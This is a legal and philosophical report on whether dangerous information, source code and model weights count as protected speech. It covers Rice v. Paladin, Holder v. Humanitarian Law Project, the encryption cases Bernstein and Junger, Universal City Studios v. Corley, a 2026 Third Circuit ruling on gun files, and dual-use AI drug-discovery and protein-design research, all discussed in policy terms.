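In 1993 James Perry murdered three people in Maryland. One victim's ex-husband had hired him, hoping to inherit $2 million held in trust for their disabled son, who was also killed. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

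The trial judge dismissed the case. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he reasoned that Perry had bought the book a year before the murders and that nothing in it commanded anyone to kill immediately. He found the book repugnant but did not consider it incitement. He would have been right if incitement were the only question, so an incitement test can fail entirely to cover a manual.

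The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in 1997. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but not step-by-step training in committing it, and that aiding and abetting a crime doesn't become lawful just because the help consists of words. The judges quoted the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who thought the law need not distinguish selling terrorists a bomb from publishing a manual that teaches them to build one. Scanlon had made much the same point about the recipe and the aerosol cans.

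The decision is narrower than this reasoning suggests, because Paladin had made an extraordinary concession. To get a ruling on the constitutional question alone, it agreed to treat as fact that it had intended criminals to use the book for murder and had assisted Perry in particular. The court said the First Amendment may in some contexts block liability when a publisher merely knows or can foresee that somebody may misuse its information. A textbook edition of the opinion, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), includes the court's assurance to broadcasters that they need not fear lawsuits over copycat crimes, since they don't intend anyone to imitate what they show. Gillman and colleagues ask students about a harder case, in which a man teaches a neighbour to make a pipe bomb while they are blowing up tree stumps, and the neighbour then uses one on a person.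 If the man meant only to clear a field, the *Rice* decision gives little reason to hold him liable.

Volokh doubts the court's further suggestion that the manual's only use was to train murderers. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, and the trial court knew of one buyer who had used the book to kill. Most of the others were probably armchair adventurers. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial. Volokh notes that people with little to lose from a lawsuit then posted the text online, so the litigation made the manual easier to get.

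The Fourth Circuit relied on the doctrine of speech integral to criminal conduct. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to force it into an illegal arrangement. The Supreme Court refused to protect words used as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". Without such a rule, governments could hardly prosecute conspiracy, blackmail or perjury. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023) the Court again said that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is unprotected. Neither case establishes that a general publication becomes part of a stranger's crime when its author did not intend the crime.

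Congress can, however, punish people for teaching even peaceful skills to designated foreign terrorist organisations. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* describes the Supreme Court's 2010 decision, by 6 votes to 3, to uphold a federal ban on giving these groups service, training or expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government argued that the law regulated only conduct, while the plaintiffs argued that it banned core political speech. Chief Justice Roberts rejected both descriptions, holding that the ban applied to the plaintiffs because of what they planned to say but was still constitutional. He reasoned that even peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy.

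The case therefore depends on who receives the lesson. The statute defines training as teaching meant to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge" (quoted in the Department of Justice's brief in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*). It also requires the teacher to know whom she is dealing with. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2010) reported that the Court ruled on speech coordinated with or directed by a designated group, and declined to say that every future use of the statute would be upheld. A laboratory that tutors such a group in attacking water plants would face serious legal trouble. The Court's decision does not cover a laboratory that, without coordinating with such a group, posts a paper for anybody to read.

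### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

The difference between persuading, instructing and equipping is easier to see in a real paper. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to look for new drugs. Its model normally proposed molecules likely to treat a disease and marked down those likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on emerging weapons threats, the company's researchers had the model favor poisonous molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

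Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They published the result but not the full list of molecules or the altered model. They did not make any of the molecules or look into how to make them.

| Part of the work | What the researchers did | What it did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The warning to chemists and governments | Published it | Persuaded readers to take precautions |
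| The finding that the model could do this quickly | Published it | Instructed a poisoner slightly, by showing that the approach was feasible |
| A general account of the change they made | Published it | Instructed in outline |
| The full list of molecules | Withheld it | Would have instructed, by identifying what to make |
| The altered model | Withheld it | Would have equipped, by doing the search for the user |
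| A method of making the molecules | Never developed one | Would have instructed, at a step where a poisoner still needs expertise |

None of this is positive instigation, since the paper urges its readers to prevent chemical attacks. Its danger lies entirely in the lower rows of the table. Leaving those parts out did little damage to the argument, although other scientists had to take some of the result on trust. The omission may also have improved safety less than it seems, since the authors said that similar software was freely available. They wrote that they could erase the molecules, "but we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

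A Microsoft-led team was more selective about what it released. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch customers who order the genes for dangerous proteins. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI could redesign such proteins so that the software often missed them. The team worked with the screening providers on a fix before publishing. The journal *Science* printed the finding without the most sensitive data and code, which an independent biosecurity organisation holds and releases to applicants it has vetted.

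The public paper gives DNA companies a reason to update their software, and the withheld material would have helped someone get past it. Vetting applicants also avoids much of the problem that worries Volokh, because qualified critics can still check the work. But somebody has to decide who is qualified, and Mill would have been wary of giving anyone that job.

### Whether a scientific finding is an opinion

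A defender of hazardous research could object that this sorting is irrelevant, because a scientific finding is an opinion in Mill's sense and so fully immune. The objection has good support in the text. Mill demands in his first chapter freedom of opinion on all subjects, "practical or speculative, scientific, moral, or theological". One person can also believe a finding and another deny it. And Mill's first reason for protecting opinions, that they may be true, seems to apply especially strongly to hazardous findings, which are generally dangerous only if they are true. The accusation against the corn dealers could start a riot even though Mill thought it false, whereas a false recipe for nerve gas would mostly waste the time of anyone who tried it.

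The usual reply is that a recipe's danger doesn't depend on convincing anyone. In both halves of Mill's example, the opinion does harm by changing what people think of corn dealers. A better argument can undo that harm in the press case, but it can't stop a working recipe from working. Software flaws are a partial exception, because a manufacturer can respond to a description of a flaw by repairing it. That is a good reason to warn the manufacturer first, as the Microsoft researchers did.

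The reply needs some refining, since people usually have to believe information to use it. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold results on nuclear fission in 1940. One withheld paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and spent the rest of the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. The withheld paper contained neither instructions nor a call to action, but it would have helped the Germans only if they had believed it, perhaps after repeating the measurement.

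But the graphite paper's German readers would have come to believe something about graphite. Nobody had to convince them that a German atomic bomb was a good idea. Scanlon's principle protects expression that changes people's minds about what is worth doing, and the paper would have changed only what its readers could do. So a narrower version of the reply still holds, which is that instructions can be dangerous without convincing anybody that the harmful act is worth performing.

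The graphite measurement is still an opinion, but this suggests that the immunity covers a finding in one role and not in another. Anybody may assert the finding, dispute it and argue about what follows from it, because that is how people learn whether it is true. The immunity gives much weaker support to distributing the same information as a working method, because a person can follow a method without joining any discussion.

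Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, reaches a similar result another way. He compares Mill's policy on speech with Mill's policy on trade, which is generally to leave people alone but allows exceptions. On this reading, even an opinion could lose its protection if it caused severe enough damage, so someone who wants to restrict nerve-gas recipes wouldn't need to show that they aren't opinions. Jacobson's wider immunity has no such exception, so a follower of Jacobson who wants the same restriction has to argue that handing out a recipe isn't expressing an opinion.

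The two roles are hard to separate when one passage plays both. A reviewer may need the exact steps to check the claim, but an attacker wants the same steps. Volokh also argues that the search for scientific truth deserves as much constitutional protection as political argument, partly because officials' politics also affect how they judge science. These considerations don't restore full immunity, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold or restrict the details.

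### From the paper to the weights

Release B, the paper on breaking into the computers that run water plants, instigates nothing, so the corn-dealer example gives no reason to punish its authors, but it doesn't give the whole paper immunity either. Mill's argument protects the claim that such attacks are possible, the evidence for it and the case for better defences. The harm principle permits society to consider restricting the working details, and the decision depends on how much they help attackers compared with the people who defend water plants. If the laboratory could warn the plants first and publish the full method after they had made repairs, a follower of Mill would find it hard to defend publishing everything at once.

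American law is probably more favorable to release B. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover academic AI research and, perhaps with less protection, commercial research. The *Rice* judges imagined someone publishing instructions "for poisoning a city's water supply" in order to help poisoners. A laboratory that wants the plants to improve their security has no such purpose. Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm would apply only if the method could plausibly kill tens of thousands of people in one attack, and most ways of disrupting a water plant couldn't.

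Release C, the weights of a model that can carry out the attack, goes further than the paper because it gives people a tool. Someone who reads the paper still has to understand it, adapt it to a particular plant and fix whatever goes wrong, and many people who would like to attack a water plant can't do those things. The model does them for anyone who can run it and name a target. In Scanlon's terms, the paper is the recipe and the weights are closer to the aerosol can. Scanlon thought the law could stop the inventor from distributing either, but people who could never have followed the recipe could still use the can.

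The main argument for publishing dangerous details is that readers need them to judge whether a paper's claims are true. This argument also applies less directly to model weights. People can test the weights, and a water company might use the model to find its own weak points, but a user can get the full benefit of the model without judging any claim. Whether the weights still express something is a separate question.

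American courts have treated a much simpler program as a criminal's tool. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), which the Fourth Circuit cites in *Rice*, the defendants distributed software that helped people record and analyse sports bets. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to apply *Brandenburg*, calling the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep its First Amendment protection. An important difference is that most of the people who download the laboratory's model may have lawful uses for it.

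## The encryption and DVD cases that first treated code as speech

The lawsuits behind the slogan "code is speech" began with a program whose author mainly wanted other people to read it, whereas the betting program in *Mendelsohn* went to people who wanted to run it. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish a new way of encrypting messages, or scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. The United States then classed encryption software as a munition. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

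### Snuffle and the licence to publish it

Bernstein called his method Snuffle. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in his case, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), he built it around a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short output from which nobody can recover the input. The export rules restricted encryption programs but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd because anyone could easily turn a hash function into an encryption program, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it.

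In a cipher of this general kind, the sender and recipient share a secret key. The program uses the hash function and the key to produce a stream of numbers that looks random to everyone else, and each number changes one character of the message. If the stream starts 3, 11, 7, 2 and each number moves a letter that many places along the alphabet, "CORN" becomes "FZYP". The recipient's program produces the same numbers from the same key and moves the letters back.

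Bernstein described Snuffle in an academic paper with equations and in two programs written in the programming language C. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He later wrote instructions in English that translated the code almost line by line. The code left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one and compiled the program into object code.

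In June 1992, Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. It told him that he needed one for the paper, the source code and the English instructions. Years of letters followed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that supported him, keeps a case archive titled *Bernstein v. US Dept. of Justice*. It includes the transcript of a 1993 phone call with an export official, which the group labels "revealing and frustrating". Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June, the State Department decided that he could publish the paper, which set out his idea in equations, without a licence. He still needed one for the source code, written in C, and for the English instructions, which followed the code closely.

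Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech, the first such ruling according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. Just before that ruling, President Clinton had moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules. Bernstein challenged those too, and Patel struck them down on the same ground in August 1997. The government appealed, and her order remained on hold during the appeal.

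Under the Commerce rules, posting encryption code on any website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. The rules exempted code printed on paper but not the same code on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

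### Why the majority found source code expressive

The appeals court upheld Patel's ruling in May 1999 by two votes to one. Bernstein had to show that the rules were closely enough connected to expression for him to challenge the licensing system as a whole without first applying for a licence and being refused. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, therefore had to decide whether encryption source code counts as expression.

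Her answer depended on how cryptographers use code. Bernstein had submitted statements from experts, including the MIT computer scientist Harold Abelson, who distinguished knowing what a square root is from knowing how to find one. An ancient method attributed to Heron of Alexandria starts with a guess, divides the number by the guess, averages the result with the guess, and repeats. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then a figure within about two millionths of the right answer. Abelson wrote this method in a programming language to show that code can express "how to" knowledge exactly.

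Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. An English description of a cipher may leave out the details its security depends on, whereas a colleague can read the code, compile it and try to break it. She didn't think it mattered that Bernstein could have explained Snuffle some other way. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, she pointed out, but that wouldn't justify requiring economists to get a licence to print them.

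The government hardly disputed that cryptographers communicate in code. It argued that code differs from a recipe or a how-to manual because it can make a computer do something without the user learning anything from it. It said the rules restricted only what the software did, so they raised no First Amendment problem.

Fletcher gave two replies. The first was that source code can't control a computer directly, because a compiler has to translate it, and that programmers write it in a language meant for people as well. This is accurate but fairly weak, because compiling takes a user only a few keystrokes. Her stronger reply was that the government's argument would let "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this shouldn't give officials the power to license speaking.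 In a footnote she argued that if function cancelled expression, the Supreme Court could have decided the case of a protester who burned his draft card just by asking whether the fire had kept him warm.

So a thing can work and still express something, but this doesn't show that a particular piece of code does. Fletcher recognised this, writing that much software "surely is not" expressive. She also distinguished the flow of scientific ideas, which she put at the centre of the First Amendment's protection, from the flow of encryption products.

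After finding the source code expressive, the majority held the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants almost no safeguards. The majority did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply to a better-designed rule, and it did not bar all restrictions on encryption code.

Abelson's "how to" knowledge is instruction, which has weaker support than opinion under the narrower reading of Mill's immunity in the previous section. The *Bernstein* majority did not need to distinguish instruction from opinion, because it was deciding whether the First Amendment applied to the code at all, and a set of instructions for other scientists was enough for it to apply.

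### The concurrence and the dissent

Judge Myron Bright supplied the second vote. He joined Fletcher because source code lets programmers communicate with one another, but he also accepted the dissenting judge's view that the same code controls computers and that the First Amendment doesn't protect it in that respect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to hear the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a building tool. He argued that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, and that few could understand a line of it. He concluded that exporting code, unlike picketing or handing out leaflets, isn't conduct people normally associate with expression. He also thought the exemption for printed code showed that the government wanted to control a working product rather than suppress academic discussion.

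Nelson did accept that Bernstein used his own code to express ideas, and would have sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him. All three judges agreed that source code can be both expressive and functional, but they disagreed about whether a few scholars' expressive use was enough to strike down a licensing system that applied to everyone.

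Fletcher had the stronger argument on that question in this case, because Bernstein had produced extensive evidence of how cryptographers use code and the government had offered none to rebut it. The record even included a National Security Agency recommendation to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas it contained. But Nelson's claim about most users is empirical and could be true of other software, so a court with a different record could reach a different result without disagreeing with Fletcher about the law.

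### Two mistakes about what *Bernstein* decided

The opinion covers only source code as cryptographers use it, though people often cite the case as holding that all computer code is protected speech. In a footnote, the majority expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle didn't involve any and nobody had offered evidence about how cryptographers might use it to communicate. The breadth of Patel's order may have encouraged the mistake. It barred the government from applying its encryption rules to anything Bernstein published, and the appeals court let it stand only because the judges didn't think they could rewrite the regulations line by line.

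The other mistake is to treat the opinion as binding law. The government asked for a rehearing en banc, meaning before a larger panel of the court's judges. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) that a majority of the judges had voted to rehear the case, and he withdrew the May opinion. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, including the one that issued it, but judges can still borrow its reasoning if they find it convincing, as they can with a law review article.

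The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department loosened its rules on publishing encryption source code, and in April the appeals court returned the case to Patel. Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome, and the case continued. *Bernstein v. United States*, his dated list of the filings, shows a new complaint in January 2002, new motions from both sides that spring, and objections to each other's evidence as late as September. Some accounts wrongly say that the parties settled or that the rule change made the case moot by leaving nothing to argue about.

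At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said that it wouldn't enforce several parts of the current encryption rules. For instance, researchers working together at a conference wouldn't have to email the government every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that Bernstein could return to court if he ever faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

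Sources differ on the date and legal ground of the ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that Patel gave the government summary judgment on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a real enough injury to sue over. Bernstein announced the dismissal on 15 October, and a news report from that week, HITB's *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (2003), gives the same date for the ruling. Bernstein's website describes the ground as ripeness, meaning that the dispute hadn't yet become concrete. Standing and ripeness overlap a good deal, and Patel's remark about a concrete threat would fit either. On both accounts, the case ended because the government wasn't threatening Bernstein with anything.

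This ending gave Bernstein most of what he wanted in practice, but no precedent. It is also slightly odd, since Fletcher had refused to rely on official assurances. She reasoned that a licensing power makes people censor themselves even if officials never abuse it.

### *Junger v. Daley*

The precedent came from the case of Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to put some encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Export officials told him that he could send the printed first chapter of his textbook abroad, including its code, without a licence, but that he would need a licence to send an electronic copy if it contained restricted software.

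The trial judge ruled against Junger in July 1998. According to Chief Judge Martin's summary on appeal, the judge had found that encryption source code was not expressive enough to deserve First Amendment protection. Martin and two colleagues on the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and some neighbouring states, unanimously reversed the decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

The *Junger* judges reasoned more broadly than Fletcher, who had looked at evidence about one scientific field. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because it gives people a way to share what they know and think about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges treated source code in general as expressive, without asking how often programmers in a given field use it that way.

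The judges used "protects" to mean roughly what this report calls coverage, since they didn't say that Junger should win. They left the functional side of code to be considered when deciding whether the code was protected, and told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny. The Commerce Department had already changed the rules by then, and the appeals court didn't decide whether either version was constitutional.

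The ACLU, the civil liberties group that backed Junger, celebrated the ruling in *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. It had good reason to, because no court withdrew the opinion. But the ruling's protection is limited. Anyone who publishes source code within the Sixth Circuit's territory can make the government justify a restriction, and the government may well succeed.

### Code addressed to machines, users and programmers

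In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered a ready-to-run program sold to the public. The program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and the defendants advertised that customers should follow its signals without second-guessing them. The regulator said the defendants had to register as trading advisers, and the court found that the First Amendment did not prevent this requirement for a program sold in that way. A customer who obeys each signal automatically acts almost as part of the machine, and the signal gives him nothing to think about.

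A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the same court considered a program called DeCSS. Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only approved players can play them, and DeCSS removed the encryption, which made the films easy to copy. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program's source code and object code on the magazine's website. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that bans distributing tools for bypassing such protections.

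As the Third Circuit later summarised these two decisions, *Corley* separates code by the person or thing it addresses:

- **A computer.** The First Amendment never protects code in its role as a set of commands to a machine, even though a programmer is in a sense communicating with the machine.
- **A user.** What a program tells the person running it may or may not have protection. It depends partly on whether the message engages the user's mind or will, as the trading signals in *Vartuli* did not.
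- **Another programmer.** Code that conveys information to somebody who can understand it is speech. This applies to object code as well as source code, because a few experts can read object code.

A programmer might study DeCSS to learn how the encryption works, while somebody else runs it to copy a film without reading the code. The court accepted that the program was speech when a programmer studied it. It then applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law restricted DeCSS for its ability to make a computer decrypt a DVD rather than for the information programmers could learn from it. The court upheld the law and an order forbidding Corley to post the program or knowingly link to it.

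The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and to the combination of a safe, which was also Scanlon's example. But a robber has to understand the combination before using it, and the judges thought this mattered. A recipe accomplishes nothing until a cook reads it and decides to follow it. Someone with DeCSS only has to click, and the court held that such a "momentary intercession of human action" doesn't make running a program any more like speech.

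*Corley* agrees with *Bernstein* that code can be expressive even though it also performs a function, but adds that the law can still regulate that function. Programmers who wanted to read DeCSS and people who wanted to use it to copy films were after the same file, so the order against Corley kept both groups from getting it on his website. The judges treated the effect on the programmers as a side effect that the law could tolerate. Someone who values code mainly as something to read would object that a court can describe almost any ban on publishing code as a ban on what the code does.

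### Kerr's padlock

The law professor Orin Kerr thought the courts had already gone wrong when they decided that code was expressive at all. In 2000 he criticized the *Junger* court's reasoning that source code is expressive because it conveys ideas about programming. A padlock also conveys ideas about padlocks to anyone who takes it apart, but nobody thinks a law on exporting padlocks raises a free-speech question. The Third Circuit quotes two of his other examples: robbing a bank is "the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank", and kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of a kick in the shins very well.

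Kerr is right that being informative isn't enough for First Amendment protection. If it were, the Amendment would cover every manufactured object, and judges would have to apply intermediate scrutiny to brake regulations. This objection is especially strong against *Junger* because the opinion relied heavily on what source code can communicate.

The best reply comes from the evidence in *Bernstein*. Fletcher asked whether cryptographers use source code to communicate ideas to one another, and the record showed that they do. They write it in a notation designed for human readers, circulate it for criticism and find mistakes in it. Padlock makers don't normally use padlocks to explain their ideas to each other. Snuffle is an especially good example because, as published, it lacked its hash function and couldn't encrypt anything. It could still show other cryptographers, and perhaps the State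 Department, that the export rules made little sense.

This reply works only for code that people use in that way. If a company distributes a program to customers who never open the source files, the evidence about cryptographers doesn't apply, and Kerr's comparison looks fair. A padlock could also sometimes pass the test. A locksmith who shows a cutaway lock to an evening class is using it to explain something, and a ban aimed at such classes would raise a free-speech question. The reply therefore answers Kerr's objection to *Bernstein* by giving up the general claim that source code is always speech.

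*Corley* instead holds that the First Amendment covers a good deal of code but allows the government to regulate what the code does. A judge who follows *Corley* will often uphold the same laws as Kerr would, but the government has to give its reasons in court, and a law that restricts far more communication than it needs to can still fail.

### What is left of "code is speech"

The slogan reasonably summarized what Bernstein and Junger were fighting for. They wanted to publish short texts for students and colleagues, and the government treated those texts as weapons. But the four cases together support a weaker claim, closer to "code can be speech, and the government can often regulate it anyway". In 2026 the Third Circuit went further and required people who invoke the First Amendment for code to show an expressive use.

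In a 2026 article opposing export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, the EFF argued that code is still speech and credited its 1990s encryption cases with helping to establish the principle. The credit is historically fair, since Patel's 1996 ruling came first and *Junger* followed, but the *Bernstein* appeal adds only its reasoning, not binding precedent. The 2026 controls also restricted who could use the models, whereas Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for others to read. Whether their argument extends to a model's weights depends on what, if anything, the weights communicate.

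| Case | What was released | Who was meant to read it | Covered? | Test | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (9th Cir. 1999, withdrawn) | Source code and English instructions for Snuffle | Other cryptographers | Yes, for source code as cryptographers use it | Prior restraint | Bernstein, until the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger* (6th Cir. 2000) | Source code for encryption programs | Students and visitors to his website | Yes, for source code generally | Intermediate scrutiny, left to the trial court | Junger on coverage; no ruling on the export rules |
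| *Vartuli* (2d Cir. 2000) | A program giving trading signals | Nobody; customers were to obey the signals | No, as sold | None needed | The regulator, on registration |
| *Corley* (2d Cir. 2001) | Source and object code for DeCSS | Programmers, though anyone could run it | Yes, as communication between programmers | Intermediate scrutiny | The film studios |

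## The 2026 ruling that code must be put to expressive use

The Third Circuit first ruled on whether the First Amendment applies to computer code in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had sued over its right to send people in New Jersey the files for a plastic pistol, and on 12 February 2026 three of the court's judges ruled unanimously against it. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but does not always do so. People who want its protection must first show that they are using the code to express something.

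### The gun files and New Jersey's law

Defense Distributed's best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number for the police to trace. The company put files for the Liberator and for parts of other guns online in 2012 and 2013, and briefly again in 2018. People downloaded the files millions of times, according to the company's request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026).

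Most of the dispute is about two kinds of file. A computer-aided design (CAD) file holds a digital model that a person can study and alter on a screen, but it isn't ready for a 3D printer. A computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) file holds a model that is ready to print. The company's collection also included text documents, such as notes on federal gun laws.

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents, citing negligence and public nuisance law. The company took the files down and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who isn't licensed as a gun manufacturer. The law applies to digital models that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make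 a gun or part of one. Its definition of distribution includes lending, displaying or advertising a file, even for free. The company resumed publishing online in 2020 but screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey.

Defense Distributed sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want the files. After a long fight over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, Judge Michael Shipp of the federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed it in September 2023. He told the plaintiffs what else he needed to know about the files and let them amend their complaint, but they appealed instead.

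### What a publisher has to show

Krause held that First Amendment coverage "cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional". Whoever claims protection for code must show that "the particular use of the code" which the law restricts involves expressing or communicating ideas. The First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent", so the government can restrict it without meeting any First Amendment test.

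Krause didn't define "particular use", but she faulted the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* for relying on the mere possibility that somebody would use source code expressively. This suggests she meant a use that somebody actually makes of the code, or intends to make. The regulation must also interfere with that use. If a law stopped a company from selling a program to the public but let universities study it freely, the company presumably couldn't get coverage for its sales by pointing to the universities.

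To decide whether a use is expressive, a court looks at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use the code in context, including exactly how its writer or user might interact with it;
- who is communicating through the code and who is meant to receive the communication, for example a programmer addressing a person or a person addressing a machine;
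- the purpose or purposes for which the code operates, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or some of both;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

*Is Code Protected Speech?* calls this a new five-factor test, which makes it sound more precise than it is. Krause didn't rank the considerations, say how many a publisher must satisfy, or apply them to any particular file. She excluded only purely functional code, so a publisher shouldn't have to prove that a program is mainly expressive, but she didn't say how much expression is enough.

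The list also leaves out danger. A program that prints guns and a program that waters a lawn face the same questions.

### Musical scores, navigation charts and viruses

The *Junger* judges had compared source code to a musical score. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, because playing music is a form of expression. But code can do a job without anybody expressing anything.

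Krause thought a navigation chart was a better comparison. Charts convey information, but courts have treated them as products rather than speech. She quoted a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision that likened an aeronautical chart to a compass and contrasted it with a book about mushrooms. She also quoted the law professor Robert Post, who argues that people are meant to rely on charts rather than respond to them. His argument is close to the reasoning in *Vartuli*, where customers simply followed a program's trading signals.

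The plaintiffs preferred to compare their files to blueprints or technical manuals, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. Each comparison fits some of the files. An engineer who opens a CAD file, measures the barrel and redesigns it uses the file much like a blueprint. Someone who loads a CAM file into a printer doesn't need to understand it, and relies on it at least as heavily as a pilot relies on a chart.

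Krause's example of computer viruses is less convincing. She pointed out that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, aren't automatically unconstitutional. That is also true under *Junger*, because the Sixth Circuit called only for intermediate scrutiny, which a law against ransomware should pass easily. The example shows that the First Amendment shouldn't protect all code from regulation, but it doesn't show that some code should fall outside the Amendment's coverage.

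The plaintiffs also argued that the First Amendment covers their files because the files are information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court had said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause replied that this remark wasn't necessary to the decision. The Court had struck down limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. This is one of the more vulnerable parts of her reasoning, because the Court also saw "a strong argument" that the data themselves were speech, as she acknowledged in a footnote.

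Krause had firmer support in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about an illegally recorded phone call between teachers' union leaders. The Supreme Court treated handing over the recording as speech because its purpose was to tell the recipient what the leaders had said. Krause took this to mean that the purpose of distributing information matters, not just the fact that it is information.

### What the complaint lacked

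Shipp had dismissed the case before either side presented evidence, so Krause and her colleagues considered only the complaint. At that stage judges accept a plaintiff's factual claims as true but disregard conclusions that no alleged facts support.

The complaint didn't identify which files the law restricted. New Jersey's law applies only to files that can program a printer, so the company was always free to send anyone its notes on federal gun laws. The complaint listed various file formats and mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator pistol. Krause wrote that, as far as the judges could tell, some of these files might contain a history of the pistol.

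The plaintiffs also gave no details of what the restricted files expressed. They called the files "an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter" and said that each one had these values "in the abstract". Krause treated these statements as conclusions. The plaintiffs might have done better with evidence like Bernstein's about cryptographers, such as examples of gun designers exchanging models to criticise one another's work.

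The court left open the possibility that gun files can be speech. Krause noted that CAD and CAM files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and said the court had "no occasion" to consider their properties. Because the dismissal was with prejudice, these plaintiffs can't bring the same claim again, but another publisher could file a more detailed complaint and persuade a court that the First Amendment covers its files.

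Commentators have described the ruling very differently. Everytown Law, whose gun-control lawyers had supported New Jersey in the case, celebrated it as confirmation that states may restrict these files. Its headline, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), overstates what Krause decided. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since the Third Circuit now recognises that some code is covered.

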